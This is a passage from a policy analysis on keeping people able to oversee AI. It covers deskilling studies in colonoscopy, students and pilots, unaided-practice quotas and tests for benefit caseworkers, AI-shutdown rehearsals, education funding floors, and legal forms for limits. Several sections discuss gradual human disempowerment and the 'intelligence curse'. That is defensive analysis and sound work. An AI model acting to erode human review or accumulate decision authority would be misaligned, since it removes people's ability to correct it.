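A caseworker who decided claims for 15 years before her agency adopted AI may lose some of her skill, but a refresher course could restore much of it. Someone who joins afterwards may never learn to decide a claim. The second problem is easier to miss because nobody's performance falls. The agency's human review could work well for a decade and then deteriorate as the older officials retire.

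Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call the second problem the "Missing Junior Loop". Employers automate routine work first, and beginners used to learn from that work. The paper models skill as a stock that grows with study and practice and fades over time:

**change in skill = δ × E^γ × (W + σP)^(1 − γ) − d × S**

Here E is time spent in education, W is time spent doing the work, P is time spent on simulated practice, and S is the current level of skill. Both σ and γ are between 0 and 1; σ measures how closely the simulation resembles the work, and γ measures how much the skill depends on theory. Skill fades at the rate d, and δ is a constant for how fast people learn.

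Because the formula multiplies education by practice, more of one cannot fully replace the other. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the AI takes over 90% of the work. Officials then gain skill at 32% of the old rate (√0.1), and their skill eventually settles at 32% of its old level. If they also spend 30% of their former working time on simulations that are half as useful as real claims, it settles at 50% (√0.25). These values are illustrative. The model is theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues did not measure how fast any profession loses its skills.

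They also point out that experts help to automate their own work, since their corrections can become training data. The agency's reviewers get their best practice from the difficult claims that the AI gets wrong, and their corrections may help train the AI's successor to handle those claims too.

### Evidence from medicine

The best-known evidence that experienced staff lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. The doctors then used the AI on some days and not on others. The paper compares 795 examinations from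 the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that heavier workloads could explain the fall. He also doubts that doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds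 that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

The decline may also have another cause. In the study's second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before they had any AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is hard to explain by lost skill alone.

A later Norwegian trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and in 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while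 using AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients it was about the same as at the start. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and disappear once the AI has gone. If so, officials could recover their skills during a long shutdown of the agency's AI, but the loss could persist during daily review, because reviewers work alongside the AI all the time.

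Both studies may also understate the risk to a benefits agency, because a doctor who uses this kind of AI still performs the whole examination and looks at the screen throughout, while an official who confirms recommendations may go months without deciding a claim from the beginning. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that existing studies do not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

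### Evidence from students and pilots

Some of the evidence about learners comes from randomised experiments, which are better at showing cause and effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on fractions. In the larger one, 585 adults worked through a set of problems, either with an AI assistant or without one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 71% of these, and the others solved 77%. The session lasted about 15 minutes.

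Participants who mostly asked the assistant for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison does not prove that asking for answers caused the lower score, but it is consistent with a school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises. In that experiment, pupils with unrestricted AI did better in practice and worse in a later test without it, but an AI tutor designed to support learning largely avoided this harm.

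Programming students show a similar pattern. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students who worked with AI scored 89% on a coding task, against 69% for 26 students who worked without it. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others. An official who signs a refusal that an AI drafted may likewise be unable to explain it to the claimant the next day.

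These experiments were short, and the participants in the fractions study had no reason to care about their scores. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also summarises a 30-month study of 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils, which is more realistic but not randomised. That study estimates that pupils who adopted AI got higher marks for homework and lower marks in closed-book exams.

Aviation has the longest experience of this problem. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks usually left to automation, such as tracking their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. If casework is similar, officials who have used AI for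 years will still process files competently but will be slower to notice that a document is missing.

None of these studies tested public officials. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people about AI in British local government and identified poor workforce readiness as a problem, but interviews cannot show whether anyone has become worse at deciding cases. A government that adopts AI for casework has to rely on evidence from other kinds of work until it tests its own staff.

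### Which skills to keep

People have long given up skills to machines, usually without regret. Few people can now navigate by the stars or use logarithm tables. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that a large body of research on earlier technologies gives reason to doubt fears of deskilling. On this view, an agency wastes public money when it pays officials to practise what software does better.

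The objection holds for many skills. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, accepts that AI will make some tasks and techniques obsolete, but argues that doing a task can also teach judgment that people still need. A doctor does not need to calculate every risk score by hand, but she has to know enough to notice an implausible one. Like the case for answerability, Yao's argument would hold even if AI made no mistakes, because people would still have to decide what the system was for and change it when it no longer served them.

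The agency can therefore ask whether officials need each skill to oversee the AI or to keep paying claimants when the AI is switched off.

| Skill | Needed for oversight? | Needed if the AI is off? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a payment by hand | No | No, if separate software can do it |
| Writing a standard letter | No | No, a template is enough |
| Knowing which rule applies | Yes | Yes |
| Noticing missing or doubtful evidence | Yes | Yes |
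| Questioning a claimant about disputed facts | Yes | Yes |
| Deciding which claims to handle first | No | Yes |

If AI becomes so accurate that reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, the agency has less need for these skills when checking individual claims. It would still need them to run the service in an emergency and to judge whether a proposed change to the criteria makes sense.

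### Deciding some claims without AI

The most direct remedy is to have officials decide a fixed share of real claims without AI. Suppose the agency sets aside 10%, or 10,000 claims a year, and divides them among 20 officials who spend the rest of their time on reviews, appeals and hardship cases. Each official decides 500 a year, a little over two a day. At 45 minutes per claim, this takes 7,500 hours a year, equal to 5 full-time posts or $300,000 at the agency's illustrative staff costs. The agency would recover about 750 of those hours, because officials would otherwise have had to review around 3,000 of these claims as proposed refusals.

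No study establishes that 10% is the right share. A government with several agencies could assign them different shares and, after two years, compare how accurately their officials work without AI.

Claimants in the 10% that officials decide without AI may get worse decisions. If officials get 8% of these 10,000 claims wrong and the AI would get 5% wrong, the agency makes 800 errors instead of 500. It would be unfair for 300 more people to get wrong decisions so that officials stay in practice.

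The agency can avoid most of this harm by running the AI after the official has recorded her decision and having a second official settle any disagreement before the decision takes effect. If the official's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, they will disagree on 1,220 claims and both be wrong on 40. A second official who settles 80% of the disagreements correctly leaves 284 errors in total, fewer than the AI would have made alone. This takes about 305 more hours, or $12,000. In practice there would be more errors, because some of their mistakes will coincide. The first official still gets her practice and also learns where she went wrong.

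People whose claims officials handle without AI may wait longer than those whose claims the AI handles. The agency should exclude from this group anyone who faces eviction or has no money for food, and set a short deadline for deciding the remaining claims. It should choose the claims at random, since managers who want to save time would otherwise pick the easiest ones.

### Simulators and tests

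Officials can practise handling urgent and unusual claims on disguised closed cases, like those used to test reviewers. These simulations put no claimant at risk, and a trainer can include problems, such as a forged tenancy agreement, that an official might not meet in years of ordinary work. They would cost $16,000 a year if each of the 20 officials spent 20 hours on them. Simulations can supplement real claims but not replace them, because they give officials less practice in questioning claimants.

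The agency also needs to test whether the practice works. It cannot judge this from officials' ordinary results, which partly reflect the AI's ability. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people consistently did worse without AI than their earlier results with it had suggested.

In an annual test, each of 20 officials could decide 50 closed claims with known answers, without AI. If the group's accuracy is near 92%, the 1,000 results would measure it to within about 1.7 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a fall to 88%. Each official's own result would have a margin of about 7.5 points, which is too wide to justify disciplining anyone. At 45 minutes per claim, the test would take 750 hours and cost $30,000. The agency should run it once before introducing the AI, because without that baseline it could not tell whether officials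 had lost a skill or never had it. If the group's accuracy falls, the agency should raise the share of claims that officials decide without AI.

### Switching the AI off

Even skilled officials cannot run the service without AI if there are too few of them. Deciding all 100,000 claims by hand would take 75,000 hours a year, or 50 full-time officials. The agency's 20 officials could decide 40,000 a year if they did nothing else. If the AI were shut down for a month, about 8,300 claims would arrive and the officials would decide about 3,300, leaving a backlog of 5,000.

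Employing 30 more people in case of a shutdown would cost $1.8 million a year, which few governments would pay. Under a cheaper plan, the agency would continue existing payments, handle the most urgent new claims first, and call on trained staff from other departments and recent retirees. The agency should rehearse the plan for a day each year. Officials might discover, for example, that they cannot open claimants' documents when the AI system is down. An inspector who has seen a rehearsal succeed will also be more willing to suspend faulty software.

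### Training duties and trainee posts

A general duty to train staff in AI would not preserve officials' ability to decide claims without it. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff have sufficient "AI literacy". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such training. Drafters should check the final wording in the 2026 amending law. Both versions concern knowledge of AI, and an official could complete a good course on how language models fail and still be unable to decide a housing claim. The agency's statute should therefore require officials to be able to decide claims unaided, and name the annual test as evidence that they can.

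Newcomers need more than a test, because they have no earlier skill to maintain. If two of the 20 officials leave each year and a replacement takes two years to train, the agency needs four trainees at any time, costing up to $240,000 a year. Trainees should have their own supply of claims so that they don't use up the ones that keep experienced officials in practice. A trainee could decide each claim first, then see the AI's answer and discuss any difference with a senior colleague. The experiments with hints and tutoring suggest that she would learn more this way than by starting from the AI's answer.

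The law should protect these posts because they are the easiest for a manager to cut. The AI already produces everything a trainee produces, so cutting the posts saves money this year, and the agency runs short of competent reviewers only when the present ones retire. Two years of training will also be too short if recruits arrive unable to follow a tenancy agreement or work out a percentage, and the agency does not control what schools teach.

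## Setting a minimum for education funding

An education funding floor is a legal minimum for public spending on education. Governments decide how much money most schools get, and schools largely determine whether the benefits agency's recruits can follow a tenancy agreement. A child who starts school at five will not be ready to review benefit claims for almost 20 years, so cutting school budgets, like cutting trainee posts, saves money at once and does its harm much later. A floor limits how much a government can save this way in each year's budget.

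### The intelligence curse

AI might also weaken a government's reasons for funding schools at all. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) starts from the same idea as Kulveit and colleagues, that states invest in people because they need them. Schools are a good investment for most rich states, which tax many kinds of work and so earn more when their citizens are better educated.

If AI did most of that work, educating a child would still cost money but would bring in very little. Drago and Laine use the example of teaching to argue that the state will have no financial reason to pay for the school, even though parents may well want a human in the classroom. They are responding to the common claim that teachers' jobs are safe because parents will always want a human teacher.

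They base this on the experience of oil-funded rentier states and expect AI to have a stronger effect. Oil runs out, so an oil state has some reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them.

Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun if taxes on AI companies grew to supply a share of government revenue like oil's in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%). By comparison, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A finance ministry could easily publish the share that comes from AI companies every year.

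The argument is about incentives, and Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist those incentives for a time. It also depends on AI replacing most human labour. As long as people work alongside AI, education could make them more valuable to the state.

### Schools in resource-rich countries

If the analogy holds, countries that depend on natural resources should spend less on education. Cockx and Francken (2016, *Natural resources*) found that greater dependence on resources went with lower public spending on education relative to GDP in data on 140 countries from 1995 to 2009. The result held after they controlled for factors including income, foreign aid and the age of the population.

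The working-paper version, Cockx and Francken's *Is there a Natural Resource Curse on Education Spending?*, also describes how this may happen. Resource dependence made governments less accountable and crowded out industries that employ skilled workers. The effect came mainly from "point-source" resources, which companies extract from a few places, such as oilfields and mines. AI revenue could be similarly concentrated if a few companies earn most of it.

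Part of the effect may come from measuring education spending as a share of GDP. Oil raises GDP, so the share can fall even if no school loses money. Controlling for income should reduce this problem but may not remove it. However, ECDPM's *From mines and wells to well-built minds* reports that resource-rich countries in sub-Saharan Africa spend less on education and health than their neighbours, and use the money less effectively.

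By contrast, Stijns, in *Natural Resource Abundance and Human Capital Accumulation*, examined 102 countries from 1970 to 1999 and found that mineral wealth markedly increased the accumulation of human capital, meaning people's education and skills. Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2015), in *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, combined 402 estimates from 33 studies and found only weak support overall for the broader claim that natural resources slow economic growth.

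These findings may differ partly because a country can have a lot of oil without depending on it. A country with large reserves and many other industries still needs skilled workers. The intelligence curse is about dependence, so it would be a greater danger to a country that depended on a few AI companies than to one that used AI throughout a varied economy.

Endrikat (2017), in *Natural resource rents, autocracy and the composition of government spending*, found that autocracy and resource dependence together reduce education spending. He suggests that autocrats have reason to fear an educated middle class that wants a say in government, and that resource income makes them less answerable to the public. Citizens are more likely to notice paying a tax than missing out on a share of oil money.

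Endrikat also found slight evidence that the same combination increases spending on social protection, such as pensions and benefits. An AI-funded state could therefore be generous to claimants while neglecting schools. Its benefits agency would then seem well funded even as fewer people were able to oversee the agency's AI.

Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. Resources provide about a third of government revenue in both Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, yet Congo is one of the five poorest countries in the world. When Norway found oil, it was already a democracy and had a competent civil service. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

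Autocracies also differ in how well they provide for their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Oman's public services grew quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small group around the president kept the money, infant deaths were still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that some autocrats provide welfare because they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from the intelligence curse, since AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolts much less threatening.

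The research therefore suggests that the risk to education spending is real but that institutions can prevent it. It also suggests that a minimum will be easiest to enforce in democracies with strong courts, which are the countries least likely to need one. The best time to adopt a minimum is while those institutions still work well and the state still needs skilled workers.

### Choosing what to measure

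A legislature can set the minimum as a share of the budget, a share of GDP or an amount per pupil. It can also reserve the revenue from a particular tax for education. These designs could require the same spending at first and then very different amounts as AI changes the economy.

An imaginary country has a GDP of $1,000 billion, a government budget of $300 billion and 4 million pupils. It spends $60 billion on education, which is 20% of the budget, 6% of GDP or $15,000 per pupil. In the last row of the table, consumer spending on AI services is assumed to rise from $50 billion to $200 billion a year as the economy grows. All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars, except the amount per pupil.

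| Minimum | Today | GDP doubles, budget stays at 300 | Pupil numbers fall by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the budget | 60 | 60 (3% of GDP) | 60 |
| 6% of GDP | 60 | 120 (40% of the budget) | 60 |
| $15,000 per pupil | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| All revenue from a 10% tax on consumers' AI use | 5 | 20 | 5 |

It may seem odd that GDP could double without any increase in the budget, but governments get much of their revenue from taxing work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour taxes:

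**maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε × (1 − α))**

Here α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, including AI, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to taxation. Suppose ε is 1. If capital's share is 40%, the government can raise at most 37.5% of GDP by taxing labour, or $375 billion in the imaginary country. If AI doubles GDP but raises capital's share to 80%, the maximum falls to 16.7% of the new GDP, or $333 billion.

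The government could tax AI profits or consumption to make up the difference. But Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational technology companies can shift their profits to low-tax countries.

If the budget stayed at $300 billion, an education floor of 6% of GDP would force the government to cut all other spending by a quarter, from $240 billion to $180 billion, and it might reasonably refuse. A minimum based on GDP therefore works only if the government can tax the growth in GDP.

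A minimum of 20% of the budget would be affordable, but education's share of GDP would fall by half. This wouldn't necessarily harm pupils, because $60 billion might still pay for the same teachers and buildings. It would harm them if salaries elsewhere rose with GDP and schools could no longer attract good teachers. If AI pushed wages down instead, the same money could hire more teachers. The drafter should therefore consider what the minimum will buy as well as its share of GDP.

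A minimum set per pupil protects what each child receives, as long as it rises with costs, and lets total spending fall when there are fewer children. With 3 million pupils, the imaginary country could spend $45 billion, or $15,000 per pupil, without giving any child less. A minimum of 20% of the budget would still require $60 billion, or $20,000 per pupil, even if hospitals needed the money more.

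### A tax on AI use

Reserving a tax on AI for education is appealing because the revenue would grow as AI spread. Irwin and colleagues propose research into a "token tax", named after the small units of text that language models process and suppliers often charge for. At a rate of 10%, a supplier would owe 10 cents on a $1 charge. The companies that provide the computing power would check how many tokens the supplier had sold.

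A token tax would apply where people use the AI, so countries without AI companies of their own could collect it. A legislature could dedicate the revenue to schools, though the proposal does not.

The tax alone would be a poor way to guarantee a minimum level of education funding. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI services that businesses sell to each other, so revenue would not grow in proportion to all the work that AI took over. The government could also use the new money to replace existing funding. If the tax raised $5 billion and the government cut its ordinary education budget from $60 billion to $55 billion, schools would gain nothing. An earmarked tax should therefore supplement a minimum for total education spending.

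### Which GDP?

A minimum of "6% of GDP" is ambiguous when a country publishes more than one measure of GDP. Norway, for example, also publishes a figure for "mainland" GDP, which excludes oil and gas. According to Statistics Norway's *Use of gross domestic product in measurement of government expenditure*, education spending averaged 6.4% of mainland GDP between 2005 and 2024, but 5.1% of total GDP. On average, the same spending would have met a 6% minimum only if measured against mainland GDP.

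The choice of GDP measure also affects international comparisons. An OECD report puts Norway's education spending in 2020 at 6.8% of GDP, compared with an OECD average of 5.1%. But Statistics Norway notes that the OECD's main education report uses mainland GDP for Norway, and that the country would rank somewhat lower on total GDP.

Statistics Norway also found that total GDP reacted more strongly to major world events, so education's share of it rose and fell without any change in education policy. A floor based on total GDP would have moved too. A country with a large AI industry could face the same choice. If it excluded AI profits, the floor would be steadier but would not rise with the AI economy. The statute should name the measure, because otherwise the government could choose whichever required less spending.

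### Indonesia's 20% rule

Indonesia's constitution requires the government to allocate at least 20% of the state budget to education. In 2026, the government allocated 769 trillion rupiah, about $43 billion, which President Prabowo Subianto called the largest education budget in the country's history. But about 223 trillion of that was for free meals for schoolchildren, pregnant women and others, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Indonesia court bars use of education budget to fund free meals*. If 769 trillion was 20% of the state budget, the education allocation without the meals was about 14%. The Jakarta Post's *Court hands education budget a win over school free meals* (2026) gives a higher figure for the meals, 268 trillion, which would reduce that share to about 13%.

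The government argued that education includes physical health and that well-fed children learn better. That is probably true, but the same argument would justify counting many other things as education. The Jakarta Post's editorial *Keep education funds in education* (2026) makes this objection and adds that kitchen workers in the programme could earn six or seven times as much as some contract teachers.

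Teachers and education groups challenged the budget, and on 30 July 2026 the Constitutional Court ruled in their favour. According to Xinhua's *Indonesia's top court rules free meal program to be separated from education* (2026), Judge Enny Nurbaningsih said the 20% was for core needs: students, teachers, other education staff, infrastructure, curricula, and evaluation and development. The judges supported the meals programme but said it needed its own funding.

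The court gave the government until 2028 to separate the two budgets completely. In 2027, the government could keep the meals in the education budget only if the meals did not reduce the required minimum for education. Uli (2026) reports in *Court ruling on free meals funding gets cautious welcome* that some of the people who brought the case criticised the court for not ordering immediate changes to the 2026 and 2027 budgets.

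Without the 20% rule, the teachers would have had no figure to enforce in court. But the government had already counted the meals as education spending for a year, and the ruling did not require it to replace the money. A drafter could define education spending from the start and require the government to add any shortfall to the next year's minimum.

AI will give governments new ways to relabel other spending as education. A government could call a data centre "education infrastructure" because schools use some of its capacity, or count a course that teaches benefits officials to operate new software. Some AI purchases do belong in the education budget, such as a tutoring program that makes pupils work through problems. The law could count only the part of a purchase that schools use for teaching.

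The government can also reduce the base. If it moved $50 billion of the imaginary country's spending into a separate public fund, the official budget would fall to $250 billion and a 20% floor would fall from $60 billion to $50 billion, even though total public spending would be the same. The base should therefore include spending by funds and companies the government controls.

### Money and learning

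A minimum for education funding guarantees spending, but it may not give people the skills they need to oversee AI. Norway, for example, spends about 150% of the OECD average per student, yet its pupils' results are only about average. Blöchliger and Mosiashvili, writing for the OECD, report that Norway's average score in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, fell by more than 25 points between 2006 and 2022. Denmark, Finland and Sweden spend less and get better results on average.

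Some of the extra money pays for small, remote schools. Norway also limits class sizes to 15 pupils per teacher in the first four grades and 20 in the next six. This rule works like a funding minimum because schools must pay for a minimum number of teachers. It has helped give Norway the smallest classes in the OECD, but Blöchliger and Mosiashvili found little measurable effect on quality. They would relax or abolish it and spend the money on better teaching and more help for disadvantaged pupils.

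Norway's experience is a good reason not to specify in detail how schools must spend the minimum, because a rule written for today's classrooms could force a government to pay for something that no longer helps. It does not prove that money makes no difference. Norway's results might have been worse with less funding, since its schools also had to adapt to a growing share of pupils from immigrant families. It also does not show what would happen in a country where classes have 50 pupils and no textbooks.

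The legislature should also require regular tests of what pupils can do without AI. Blöchliger and Mosiashvili warn that Norway's plans to abolish its national tests could harm quality and fairness. Tests would be even more important under a funding floor, because a government could otherwise point to its spending while pupils' skills declined.

### Educated people without power

A minimum for education funding might not preserve human influence, even if it produced excellent schools, because it doesn't make the state need its citizens. If the state no longer needed them, well-educated people could understand exactly what the government was doing and still be unable to stop it.

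Drago and Laine's remedies reflect this problem. The Intelligence Curse recommends technology that makes human work more productive, so that states and companies keep needing people, and warns that "institutional solutions alone won’t be stable". An education funding floor is an institutional solution.

Human oversight of AI cannot work without educated people. *Repaying the inheritance* (2026), an essay published by the American think tank Brookings, compares language models with pocket calculators. Schools generally teach arithmetic before they let pupils rely on a calculator, so that pupils can recognise an implausible answer. Using a language model requires more knowledge, because it can give wrong answers confidently and often frames the problem as well as solving it.

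For example, the benefits agency's AI might treat $3,000 from a claimant's sister as income and calculate that the claimant earns too much to qualify. The arithmetic is right, but the money was a loan. An official who can only check the arithmetic will approve the refusal. To find the mistake, she has to ask whether the money should count as income.

The Brookings essay calls for much more investment in training teachers, and for universities and professional bodies to test students without AI, but it does not propose a spending floor. The case for using a floor to limit AI's authority is an inference: funding helps schools teach, education helps people judge AI's work, and people who can judge it are better able to keep control of decisions. Norway's results show that funding does not always help schools teach, and the objection about power shows that people who can judge AI's work may still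 fail to keep control of decisions.

Education funding should cover everyone, even though a government could train a few thousand reviewers for much less money and the agency needs only a few recruits a year. Claimants have to understand a refusal letter and explain why it is wrong, and jurors, journalists and voters have to judge what officials tell them. A small group of trained overseers would also depend on the government for their training and jobs, which could make them reluctant to criticise it.

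Education may also give people some political power. If Endrikat is right that autocrats underfund schools because they fear educated citizens, those citizens must have some ability to resist them. But he notes that researchers still disagree about how different levels of education affect democracy, so this effect is too uncertain to rely on as a safeguard. Educated people will have more influence if the law also reserves offices for them and gives them a right to challenge decisions.

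### Drafting the floor

A combined minimum would avoid the main weaknesses of each measure:

> 1. Each year the government must spend on education at least 20% of all public spending, or the previous year's required amount per pupil adjusted for the cost of providing the same education, whichever gives the larger total.
> 2. Public spending includes spending by government-controlled funds and companies.
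> 3. Only spending on teaching, school staff, school buildings, teaching materials, curricula and assessment counts as education. Other spending does not count merely because it helps pupils learn.
> 4. An auditor who reports to the legislature must publish the total. The government must add any shortfall to the next year's minimum.
> 5. A body independent of the education ministry must regularly test how a sample of pupils perform without AI and publish the results.

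In the imaginary country, the minimum would start at $60 billion. If the budget and GDP both doubled, the minimum would rise to $120 billion. If the budget instead fell to $250 billion, the per-pupil amount would keep the minimum at $60 billion, or 24% of the budget.

The clause would make it harder to spread cuts evenly across services in a crisis. If the budget fell from $300 billion to $250 billion and education kept its $60 billion, spending on everything else would have to fall from $240 billion to $190 billion, a cut of about 21%. The legislature could allow a lower minimum for one year in an emergency and require the government to make up the difference within three years. But a government that no longer needed educated workers would have a strong incentive to declare an emergency or repeal the minimum.

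## Keeping the limits in force when they become costly

A government that wanted to repeal an education funding floor would probably also want to weaken human review and human office-holding, since all three cost money that it could save by giving AI more authority. Kulveit and colleagues describe two difficulties with keeping such limits. The incentive to evade a limit grows with the value forgone by keeping it, and a country that limits AI while others do not may fall behind them.

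### Why the pressure grows

A limit can become harder to defend as the AI improves, even if the limit's cost stays the same. In the benefits agency example, reviewing the 30,000 proposed refusals costs $300,000 a year. If officials correct half of the 1,500 wrong ones, each correction costs $400. If a better system gets only 1% of refusals wrong and officials still correct half of the errors, they make 150 corrections at $2,000 each.

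The agency could evade the rule without openly breaking it. Cutting each review from 15 minutes to two would save $260,000 a year, and an official would still sign every refusal. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to be similarly tempted to hand authority to AI, whatever the law intends.

Countries face competitive pressure in defence, economic development and regulation because those that rely on people may lose ground to those that rely on AI. If only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence.

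This competitive pressure varies a lot between decisions. A military command that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. But benefit agencies have no foreign competitors, and spending $300,000 on review will not weaken a country against its rivals. Limits on benefit decisions should therefore be easier to keep than limits on weapons decisions.

### Stopgaps and what should follow them

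Kulveit and colleagues conclude that limits on AI's influence will probably be "mostly" stopgaps, though useful ones on the way to better solutions. They want governments to strengthen human influence as well as restrict AI. Their suggestions include faster and more representative democratic processes, a requirement that AI outputs be understandable to people, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests.

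*Gradual Disempowerment* calls for research into "ecosystem alignment", or how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving human interests. It acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. *The Intelligence Curse* warns that states may lose their reasons to invest in people while reformers are still building the institutions meant to protect those people.

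The conclusion that these limits are a stopgap is a prediction based on incentives, and some costly limits have lasted. Several countries have kept jury trials for centuries, although judges sitting alone would be cheaper. But no alternative to juries has improved every few months, as AI systems do. Someone drafting a limit can accept the prediction and still want the limit, because it gives people time to find something better and keeps officials capable of taking the work back from AI.

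### The case for faster adoption

Limits could also leave a government too weak to protect its citizens. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US government is adopting AI too slowly. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely to involve AI as public-sector ones, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts.

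Vaintrob gives three reasons to speed up. The first is that advanced AI may cause crises that develop too fast for governments to handle at their present speed. Regulators without good tools might not understand what AI companies and their systems were doing. Agencies have to start before a crisis because they need years to buy systems, train staff and update their data.

The second reason concerns democracy. Companies that use AI well will gain money and lobbying power, and an agency with little expertise will depend on its suppliers to tell it what their products do. Power could also shift within government, as offices that use AI take over work from those that don't. A legislature that reads documents without AI would struggle to oversee a ministry that uses AI to produce them.

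Slow adoption now makes rushed adoption more likely later. After a crisis or a change of government, agencies might bring in AI all at once, with little testing. By then the systems would be more capable and more dangerous to deploy carelessly, and fewer companies might supply them.

This is a serious challenge to the case for limits, because citizens also lose influence if their government cannot regulate AI companies. But a government can adopt AI without giving it decision authority. In many of Vaintrob's examples, such as scanning markets for signs of manipulation, an official could still make the decision. The conflict is greater in work such as cyber defence, where waiting for a person to approve each step could let an attack succeed.

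Vaintrob also warns that hasty adoption could let whoever controls the AI systems subvert democratic decisions. She favours a few strong safeguards that are easy to follow, because overstretched agencies will drop burdensome ones. She also wants these safeguards to keep working as AI improves and during crises.

If a recession doubled claims, the benefits agency would need ten reviewers for refusals instead of five. If the statute had no rules for emergencies, a minister might suspend review altogether. The statute could let the agency pay claims provisionally without review in an emergency, while still requiring review of every refusal.

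### A sceptic's alternatives

In the LessWrong post *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts the usual remedies for disempowerment and looks for measures with a high payoff relative to their difficulty. He thinks a small group could well gain far too much power, but doubts that this process would disempower everyone.

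His first choice is mandatory interoperability. AI companies would have to let outsiders customise their models in depth, so that many organisations could compete to offer versions that serve users faithfully. His second is to give each person an AI representative that advises them and pursues their interests. His third is to make the public more aware of what AI can do, so that people negotiate while they still have power.

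Drago and Laine favour technology that makes people working with AI more productive, but Greenblatt gives it low priority. He argues that companies already have huge incentives to build it and that it may not prolong the period in which human work is valuable. He considers preserving democracy and redistributing wealth worthwhile, but less useful to work on now. He does not assess human review or education funding directly, and he spent only about an hour and a half on the post.

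Commenters on the post questioned whether representatives would help people who had nothing left to bargain with. One asked what would happen if an individual had a weak model while the government ran thousands of copies of a stronger one. Another replied that powerful groups disagree among themselves, so spreading capable AI more widely could still make abuse harder.

Representatives could help claimants at the benefits agency by explaining refusal letters, finding missing evidence and drafting appeals. If they raised the share of wrongly refused claimants who appealed and won from 40% to 80%, the agency would correct 1,200 of the 1,500 wrong refusals instead of 600. They might also help a fifth of the 28,500 correctly refused claimants to appeal, which would add 5,700 cases.

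These appeals would achieve nothing unless someone had the power to change the result, so Greenblatt's second proposal works better alongside a right to human review than in place of it.

### Procurement rule, statute or constitution

The legal form of a limit largely determines how easily a government can remove it.

| Form | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement rule | A government can adopt it quickly and build the limit into the software it buys | The next government can drop it just as quickly |
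| Statute | Claimants can enforce it in court, and repeal requires a vote | A new majority can repeal it |
| Constitution | A government short of money cannot easily remove it | A government that finds it harmful cannot easily remove it either |

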